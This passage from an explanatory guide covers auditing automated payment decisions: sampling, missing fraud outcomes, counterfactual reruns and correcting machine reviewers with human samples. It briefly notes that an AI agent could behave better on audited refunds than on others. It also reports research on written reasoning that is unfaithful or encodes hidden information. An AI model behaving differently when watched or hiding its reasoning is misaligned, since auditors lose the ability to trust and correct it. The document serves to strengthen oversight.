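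In one paper's simulations, choosing transactions in proportion to their value required fewer reviews than giving each transaction an equal chance of selection, especially when a few transactions were much larger than the rest. The accounting firm PwC helped fund the work, and the paper reports no trial in a real audit.

The strongest test on real records comes from *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022), which used US tax audits from 2006 to 2014. The researchers worked with the tax authority, the IRS, which had chosen the returns at random and checked them almost line by line. They could therefore see what each selection method would have found. Each method could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and received the audit results a year later.

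| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted amounts first | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% |
| Unequal chances, with correction | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% |
| Equal chances | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% |

The average error measures whether a method's estimates are consistently too high or too low, and the spread measures how much they vary between trials. Sampling with unequal chances and correcting the estimate found nearly as much unpaid tax as selecting only the highest predictions, and almost eliminated the average error. But the spread was twice that of an equal-chance sample, so a single estimate could easily be wrong by a third. Another version reduced the spread to 24.5% but found $1 million less in unpaid tax.

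A small amount of random selection improved the risk-based approach. When the researchers chose about 10% of the returns at random and the rest by predicted amount, the average error fell from 16.4% to 6.1%. A model trained only on the cases it selected gets little data for correcting its errors on other cases. A payment firm that retrains its risk score on audit results would have the same problem.

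The same pattern probably holds for payments, since it follows from how each method chooses its cases. The exact figures will not carry over, because unpaid tax can be thousands of times larger on one return than on another, while most of the example firm's payments are small.

### Making the selection hard to predict

The correction works only if the auditor samples actions at random. If an auditor always reviews refunds above $500, a dishonest employee can issue refunds of $490. If engineers keep adjusting an AI agent to fix the errors the auditor finds, the agent could also behave better on the reviewed refunds than on others, without anyone intending it.

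Shekhar and colleagues give another reason for sampling at random. If the auditor examines payments in order of size and finds no errors, the remaining payments could still all be wrong. The auditor would have to examine $79 million of the $80 million to be sure that errors are within the $1 million limit. A random sample of 240 supports the same conclusion, with a 5% risk of being wrong, because nobody could have arranged for the errors to fall outside the sample.

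The example firm's auditor could use the tamper-evident log to keep the selection secret until it is too late to change anything:

1. The firm closes the day's log and sends the auditor its root hash.
2. The auditor draws a secret random number.
3. Software combines that number with each case number, hashes the result and treats the hash as a number between 0 and 1. It selects a high-risk decision if the number is below 0.05, and any other decision if it is below 0.0005.
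4. The auditor keeps the random number so that someone else can repeat the selection.

Hashing a day's 67,000 fraud decisions takes less than a second. The main drawback is the wait until the log closes, which makes this method unsuitable for stopping a payment before it leaves.

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for reviewing decisions as they happen. An expert reviews every decision whose confidence score is below a threshold and a random sample of those above it. When the expert finds an error in the random sample, the threshold rises sharply, because that error represents many that were not reviewed. When the expert finds an error below the threshold, the threshold falls slightly. The method aims to keep the share of errors that escape review near a chosen level, such as 10%.

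The guarantee allows the system's errors to change in response to earlier reviews, because each spot check is a fresh random draw. It assumes that the expert is always right, and it is weak when errors are rare. The possible gap between the chosen level and the real one is at least:

1 / (spot-check rate × number of errors)

If the example firm made 2,780 errors a month and spot-checked 0.05% of decisions, the margin in the guarantee would be about 72 percentage points after a month, making the guarantee almost useless, and about 6 points after a year. Spot-checking 1% would reduce the margin to 3.6 points within a month, but would take around 1,650 hours of review. The researchers tested their methods on harmful requests to chatbots, text annotation and data labelling, but not on payments.

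### What to select for each aim

No single sample serves every aim well, so the example firm's auditor would do better to combine several. The table assumes that each review takes five minutes, or ten for a treasury move.

| Aim | What to select | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a fault in any part of the business | At least 59 random actions from each of 20 groups, such as countries or card types | 98 hours a month | Henderson and colleagues tested a minimum for each risk group on tax returns |
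| Test the accounts | Every treasury move above $333,333, perhaps 30 a month, and a monetary unit sample of the rest | 5 hours for the largest moves, about 40 for the sample | Long-standing practice, and simulations by Shekhar and colleagues |
| Check the treatment of vulnerable customers | 299 extra refusals and freezes that affected them | 25 hours a month | Indirect evidence from hiring |
| Check a new version | 299 random decisions from its first day | 25 hours for each release | None of these studies tested it |
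| Stop people or software from predicting the sample | A random draw after the log closes | Almost no review time | Mathematical proofs, but no test on payments |

With one release a month, this comes to about 193 hours, a little more than one full-time job. A firm with weekly releases would need about 75 more hours.

The minimum of 59 is meant for faults that affect at least 5% of a group, and could easily miss one that affects 0.5%. Raising it to 299 would take almost 500 hours. An auditor with less time could use fewer groups, but this could hide a badly treated group inside a larger one.

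Sampling more decisions about vulnerable customers is better for measuring how the firm treats them than for finding each person it has harmed. In the hiring study, choosing decisions by the candidate's group found 6% of the harmed candidates, no better than chance. The firm also has to decide who counts as vulnerable. It may know that a shopper has had three declines in a month, but not that the shopper has just lost a job, and collecting that information would create a new privacy risk.

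An action can be eligible for several of these samples, which raises its chance of selection. Suppose one random draw takes 10% of a new version's decisions and a separate draw takes 5% of the refusals that affected vulnerable customers. A refusal in both groups has a 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 14.5% chance of selection, so an error found there counts as about seven errors when estimating the total. The software should save this probability with each selected action, because the auditor may be unable to work it out later.

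Auditors should also examine odd payments they notice. However, they should count any error they find this way as a single error and not extrapolate from it to other payments, because they did not select the payment at random.

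## Deciding whether a sampled action was wrong

A reviewer has to decide whether the software got each sampled action right. Without a fixed standard, the reviewer may only check whether the action looks reasonable, and most wrong actions look reasonable. The auditor should therefore choose what to compare each kind of action with before seeing any results.

| Kind of work | What to compare the action with | When the answer is available |
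|---|---|---|
| Payment routing | The contract fees and each acquirer's approval rate at the time | The same day |
| Fraud scoring | Later events, such as a dispute or the cardholder's confirmation | After several months for approved payments, and usually never for declined ones |
| Reconciliation | Source documents, such as the acquirer's statement and the shop's refund record | When the documents arrive |
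| Treasury work | The firm's written policy, and the balances and forecasts available at the time | The same day |

In routing, an acquirer with a higher fee can be the right choice if it approves more payments. Suppose acquirer A charges the example firm 60 cents for a $40 payment and acquirer B charges 52 cents, but A is approving 95% of payments that hour and B only 80%. The firm earns $1.20 from the shop if the payment goes through. On average, it makes 0.95 × ($1.20 − $0.60), or 57 cents, by choosing A and 0.80 × ($1.20 − $0.52), or 54 cents, by choosing B. A reviewer who looked only at the fee table would wrongly mark the choice of A as an error.

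For purchases by AI agents, a price above the quote doesn't prove an overcharge. In the generated payments of *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), 14.6% of honest purchases cost over 15% more than the quoted price, while overcharges range from 15% to 70% above it. No fixed percentage separates the two, so a reviewer needs the seller's reason for the difference. The benchmark also assumes that 65% of retried payments go through twice. Each payment matches the order, so a reviewer who checks only one will find nothing wrong.

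To check a reconciliation, the reviewer needs documents that the matching software did not write. If a deposit is 90 cents short, the acquirer's statement can show whether the difference was a card fee or a refund. The firm's ledger is not independent evidence, because the software posted the entry there.

Some cases will remain unresolved because a document is missing or fits two answers. If a reviewer checks 299 matches, finds three wrong and can't resolve six, the error rate in the sample is between 1% and 3%. Reporting only the 1% would treat every unresolved match as correct. Reviewers may also disagree, so a second reviewer should judge some cases without seeing the first reviewer's answers.

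### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

A sound decision can turn out badly, and a poor one can do no harm. Treasury moves show the difference most clearly:

| | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sound decision | An $80,000 transfer covers the day's payouts | A shop recalls a product overnight, and the refunds empty the account |
| Poor decision | A transfer breaks the firm's limit for one bank, but the bank stays open | The software uses yesterday's balance, and payouts fail |

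The reviewer should see the balance and forecast the software had at four in the afternoon, without later corrections, and judge the move before learning how it turned out. An auditor who judged by outcomes alone would blame the software for the recall and overlook the broken limit.

Peng and colleagues apply a similar rule in their tests of financial agents. They date each company filing by when it became public, not by the period it covers. An agent making a trading decision can use only information that was public by the previous day's close. They also found that agents in hedging tasks could end with a profit despite opening, holding and closing their positions inconsistently.

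With fraud scores, the auditor can distinguish bad decisions from bad outcomes by looking at many payments together. Suppose a firm declines payments that score 0.93, and that score means a 93% chance of fraud. About 70 of every 1,000 payments declined at that score should then come from honest shoppers. Each of those 70 declines harms someone, but they are consistent with an accurate model. If 300 come from honest shoppers, the model is faulty. The auditor should report both the number of honest shoppers refused and whether the scores were accurate, because a firm can use an accurate model with a cut-off that is too strict.

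### The missing outcome of a declined payment

When a cardholder disputes a thief's payment, the bank takes the money back through a chargeback. A declined payment produces no chargeback, whether the shopper was a thief or the cardholder.

Missing outcomes can outnumber known ones. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, trained a fraud system on about 2.06 million approved eBay payments with known outcomes and 3.91 million blocked ones without. They used a newer model's risk scores in place of the missing outcomes. At the same level of fraud caught, their system was 2.4 to 4.7 percentage points more precise, measured by value, than one trained only on approved payments. The gain doesn't show how many blocked shoppers were honest, because the risk scores are themselves predictions.

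*Virtual Control Group* (Tocker, 2022) describes the same problem at Meta, which cannot directly observe how often it blocks honest users. Reviewers can label blocked cases by hand, but Tocker notes that their labels are extremely noisy. Without knowing the outcome, a reviewer can judge whether a decline followed the rule or looked reasonable, but often can't tell whether it was right.

Companies' own error figures are hard to check. Stripe's *How we built it*, a page from about 2023, claims that its fraud system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments and that roughly one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent. If both figures describe the same payments, a million payments include about 1,000 frauds and about 1,000 wrongly blocked purchases, so at least half of the payments Stripe blocks would be legitimate. The page doesn't explain how Stripe measured the 0.1%.

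Outcomes for approved payments arrive late. ServiceNow's *Reason codes supported in Dispute Rules Content Pack for Visa* (2024) gives a limit of 120 days for fraud disputes, so a cardholder could dispute a payment made on 31 March until 29 July. Qu and colleagues tested their system on payments up to 31 July 2026 but counted only disputes recorded by 1 September. Under Visa's limit, cardholders could still dispute most of the later payments after that date.

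*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points out that some customers report fraud within days and others take months, and that the early reports may not represent the later ones. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) describes accounts that were not on a platform's list of known fraudsters when a detector flagged them. The platform later banned many of them in other fraud cases, so an auditor who had counted them all as false alarms would have been wrong about those.

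Late outcomes also make it harder to justify leaving decisions to software. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) tested a policy that allows automatic decisions only while recent audit results support them. In one data set, with 10% of transactions audited, the evidence was sufficient 25.4% of the time when results arrived immediately and 2.9% of the time when they arrived seven periods late.

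### Letting some declined payments through

The firm can learn the missing outcomes by approving a small random share of the payments it would have declined. Michael Manapat, who worked on fraud models at the payment company Stripe, described this method in a 2018 talk, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*. In his invented example, a model marks 100,000 payments for blocking, and the firm lets 5,000 of them through. If 1,000 of those turn out to be honest, the model is wrong on about a fifth of the payments it marks, or about 20,000.

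The example firm declines 60,000 payments a month. If it approved 1% of these as a test, it would let through 600 payments worth $24,000. Suppose 2,000 of the 60,000 declines are wrong. About 20 of the 600 payments would then come from honest shoppers and the other 580 from thieves, so the test would cost about $23,200 a month in fraud. Multiplying the 20 honest payments by 100 gives an estimate of 2,000 wrong declines a month, with a 95% range of about 1,200 to 3,100.

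The firm has to wait for disputes to come in before counting. If cardholders dispute only 80% of the 580 thefts in the first month, the other 116 look like honest purchases, and the estimate rises from 2,000 to 13,600. Some thefts may go unreported even after every deadline has passed, because the victims never noticed the charge. If 2% go unreported, the estimate is about 3,200. The method is least reliable when nearly all the declined payments are fraudulent, because a few unreported thefts can then outnumber the honest purchases.

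To reduce the cost, Manapat suggests approving more payments just above the cut-off, where the model is least certain, and very few with the highest scores. But if an honest shopper's payment is approved after having only a one-in-10,000 chance, it adds 10,000 wrong declines to the estimate. Stripe's measurements jumped when payments like this entered or left the 90-day period it was tracking. Wrong declines are therefore hardest to count among the payments with the highest scores.

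Manapat recommends treating all of a shopper's attempts in one session as a single case, because a thief may try the same card ten times. The firm should then approve or block the whole session.

The main ethical objection is that the firm knowingly exposes other people to theft. The cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it, and the shop can lose both the goods and the money. At a minimum, the firm should get the shops' agreement, cover every loss and keep the payments small. It should also exclude payments it is legally required to block. The estimate will then cover only the kinds of payment that had a chance of approval.

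A less harmful option is to ask the customer for more proof. *Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) reports a three-month trial in which an app asked customers to verify their payment method for 12,474 suspicious transactions. The system passed 7,612 of them, and only 12 led to chargebacks. Blocking every suspicious transaction would have refused thousands of payments that nobody later disputed. The system blocked the other 4,862, and the app's operator did not share data on how many of those customers were honest.

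### What complaints can add

Complaints can reveal a problem before statistics do. Shopkeepers may know customers whom the fraud model does not recognize, and if several shops complain in the same week about how it handled their regular customers, the auditor has good reason to check the latest software release. A complaint also gives the auditor a person to contact and, often, documents that prove who made the purchase.

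Complaints can't show how often the model is wrong, because most wrongly declined shoppers will probably never complain. If 2% of 2,000 wrongly declined shoppers complain, the firm receives 40 complaints. If the firm makes the complaint form easier to find and 5% complain, it receives 100, even though the model hasn't changed. Thieves can complain too, so each complaint still needs an investigation.

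### Why stated reasons are not enough

An AI agent can write a fluent explanation of its decision, but the explanation is faithful only if it reflects what produced the decision. Suppose an agent reviews the shopper's complaint, upholds the decline and writes that the card came from another country. It may have upheld the decline for that reason, or it may have relied on an old memo that it didn't mention.

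*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) gives several reasons why a model's written reasoning may be unfaithful. The model may justify an answer after reaching it, or write text that helps it reach the answer without describing how. It could also encode information that a reader can't see. No leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some, but their tests and reporting differ.

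Stated reasons still contain useful information. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), one model tried to predict how another would behave. For the best-performing models, reading the other model's explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. But in an example about a car and pedestrians, a model acted against its own explanation when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders. In August 2025, Von Arx and Deng of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, argued that written reasoning may be highly informative even when it is unfaithful.

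The auditor can't rely on a single faithfulness score. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) argues that scores depend on which classifier judges the explanations. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), earlier tests focused almost entirely on proprietary models or a single family of open ones, so there may be little evidence about the model a firm uses.

Giving an unfaithful reason for a credit decision can break the law. Guda and colleagues quote the US rule that the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered". If the example firm offered instalments and copied an agent's explanation into a refusal letter, the letter could be inaccurate even if the refusal was correct.

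Code is better evidence of what a system used than a model's explanation. Qu and colleagues had a language model write the code that scored blocked payments during training, and gave it 14 inputs to choose from. The finished code uses two. In a note in the code, the model wrote that it left out older risk scores to avoid "stale-model noise". Anyone can confirm from the code that it ignores those scores, but the note is only the model's account of why.

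### Rerunning a case with changed inputs

An auditor can test the reason given for a decision by changing the factor it cites and rerunning the software. If the decision stays the same, that factor didn't decide the case by itself. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this test on language models. Each model generates a change meant to reverse its own answer, and the researchers check whether it does.

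For the declined $40 payment, the auditor might get these results from the saved March model:

| Card's country | Time since last purchase | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain (original) | 11 minutes (original) | 0.93 | Decline |
| Same as the shop's | 11 minutes | 0.88 | Approve |
| Spain | 3 hours | 0.89 | Approve |
| Same as the shop's | 3 hours | 0.62 | Approve |

Either change would have led to approval, so it would be misleading to call the card's country the only reason. The reruns also don't show whether 0.93 was a sensible score. To judge that, the auditor needs the outcomes of similar payments.

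Changing an input can produce an unrealistic case. A Spanish card with an American billing address may be so rare that the model's score for it is unreliable. Another input can also carry the same information. If the firm removes the card's country but leaves the currency, the score may hardly change even if the model scores foreign cards more strictly.

When testing an agent, the auditor should first rerun the unchanged case, because the answer may vary by chance. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o mini, a small model from OpenAI, changed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1. If the agent upholds the decline in 18 of 20 unchanged runs but only 6 of 20 runs without the old memo, that is strong evidence that the memo mattered. A drop from 18 to 16 could easily be chance.

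The reruns must use a test copy that can't move money. The copy can return the tool replies saved in March, but if the input is changed, the agent may look up something it didn't request then. The auditor then has to make up a reply, and the result depends partly on that reply.

### How accurate machine reviewers are

A machine reviewer is a model that judges whether another system's action was right. It could check all 2,000,000 reconciliation matches against their documents, but tests on financial records suggest it would make many mistakes.

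Peng and colleagues tested 30 agents, each a different combination of model and software, on 67 auditing cases from US company filings. In each case, the agent had to find a reported figure and recalculate it from related figures. The most accurate agent got 54.73% of the cases right. Most failures were calculation errors, which ordinary code can prevent, so a payment firm should use it for the arithmetic. Company filings are also more complicated than the record of a $40 deposit, so accuracy on simple matches could be much higher.

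In an older test, language models were better at noticing errors than explaining them. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 financial statements that each contained one planted error. Both models recognised every sampled statement as wrong. GPT-4 located the faulty entry 73.7% of the time, but completed the whole task, which included giving the accounting rule and the correction, only 4.1% of the time. Newer models would probably do better, but an auditor should still score the flag, the explanation and the correction separately.

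### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

A machine reviewer is most useful when it detects errors that the audited system misses, but two language models may fail on the same cases. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were correlated, more strongly among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

Using machine judges from different providers may not help much. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that such judges were about as correlated as those from the same provider. The two studies differ on how much the provider matters, perhaps because they used different tasks and measures, but neither supports treating judges from different providers as independent.

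A different type of judge may not be independent either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster type of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of its confident errors, even when they used more compute.

Suppose three machine reviewers each miss 20% of 2,000 wrong matches. If their misses are independent, all three overlook the same match 0.8% of the time, leaving 16 undetected errors. If they all miss the same matches, 400 remain. All three reviewers approved every undetected error in both cases, so their agreement alone doesn't show how many errors remain.

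The auditor should give the machine reviewer the source documents but not the audited agent's explanation, since a persuasive explanation could lead the reviewer to the same mistake. People should also check a random sample that includes matches on which the reviewer and the agent agree, because an auditor who investigates only their disagreements will miss the errors they share.

### Correcting the machine with a human sample

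If people check a random sample, the auditor can measure the machine reviewer's mistakes and correct its total. This method is called prediction-powered inference, and it uses the same kind of correction as the estimates from risk scores described earlier:

corrected error rate = machine's rate for all actions + average of (human finding − machine finding) in the sample

Each finding counts as 1 if the action was wrong and 0 if it was right. Suppose the machine flags 0.60% of the month's reconciliation matches, or 12,000 of them, and people check 2,000 random matches:

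| | People find it wrong | People find it right |
|---|---|---|
| Machine flags it | 3 | 9 |
| Machine does not flag it | 2 | 1,986 |

People found 5 errors and the machine flagged 12, so the average difference is (5 − 12) / 2,000, or −0.35%. The corrected rate is 0.60% − 0.35% = 0.25%, or about 5,000 wrong matches a month. Without the correction, the auditor would have reported about 12,000.

But the human sample gives 0.25% without any help from the machine, since 5 / 2,000 is also 0.25%. It is also the more precise of the two. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the formula for the uncertainty of the corrected rate. With 2,000,000 machine verdicts, nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the human sample:

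- Human sample alone: √(0.0025 × 0.9975 / 2,000) = 0.11 percentage points
- Corrected machine rate: √((11 / 2,000 − 0.0035²) / 2,000) = 0.17 percentage points

The 11 is the number of mistakes the machine made in the sample, nine false flags and two misses. The matching software made only five. The correction therefore has to estimate the machine's mistakes, which are more common and more variable than the software's errors. As a rough rule, the machine's verdicts improve the estimate of the software's errors only if the machine makes fewer mistakes than the software.

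A machine this accurate would be much more useful after a bad release. If 5% of matches were wrong and the machine still made only 11 mistakes in the sample, the standard error would fall from 0.49 percentage points with human review alone to 0.17 with the machine added. People working without the machine would need to do more than eight times as many reviews to get the same precision.

PPI++, an improved version of the method, gives the machine's verdicts a weight between 0 and 1. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) shows that a weight of 0 produces the estimate from the human sample alone, and a weight of 1 produces the original method's estimate. In the example, the best weight is about 0.25, which lowers the standard error to 0.10 points. This has the same effect as about 350 extra human reviews, or 29 hours of work at five minutes each.

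The auditor has to estimate the weight from the same sample, which contains only three errors that both the machine and the people found. According to *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), PPI++ should do no worse than the human sample alone when the sample is large, but earlier research found that the original method can do worse when there are very few human labels. The paper's software requires at least 15 labels. At an error rate of 0.25%, a sample of 15 would contain no errors 96% of the time, so an auditor of rare errors needs far more labels.

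*Noisy but Valid* (2026) instead estimates the machine's detection and false-alarm rates from the human sample. Here the machine caught three of five errors, which is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The auditor could measure that rate more precisely by planting known errors, but the result would apply to real errors only if the planted ones were equally hard to detect.

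All these methods assume that the human findings are correct. If the reviewers and the machine both missed two more wrong matches in the sample, the sample's true error rate would be 0.35%, but the rate from human review and the corrected rate would both still be 0.25%.
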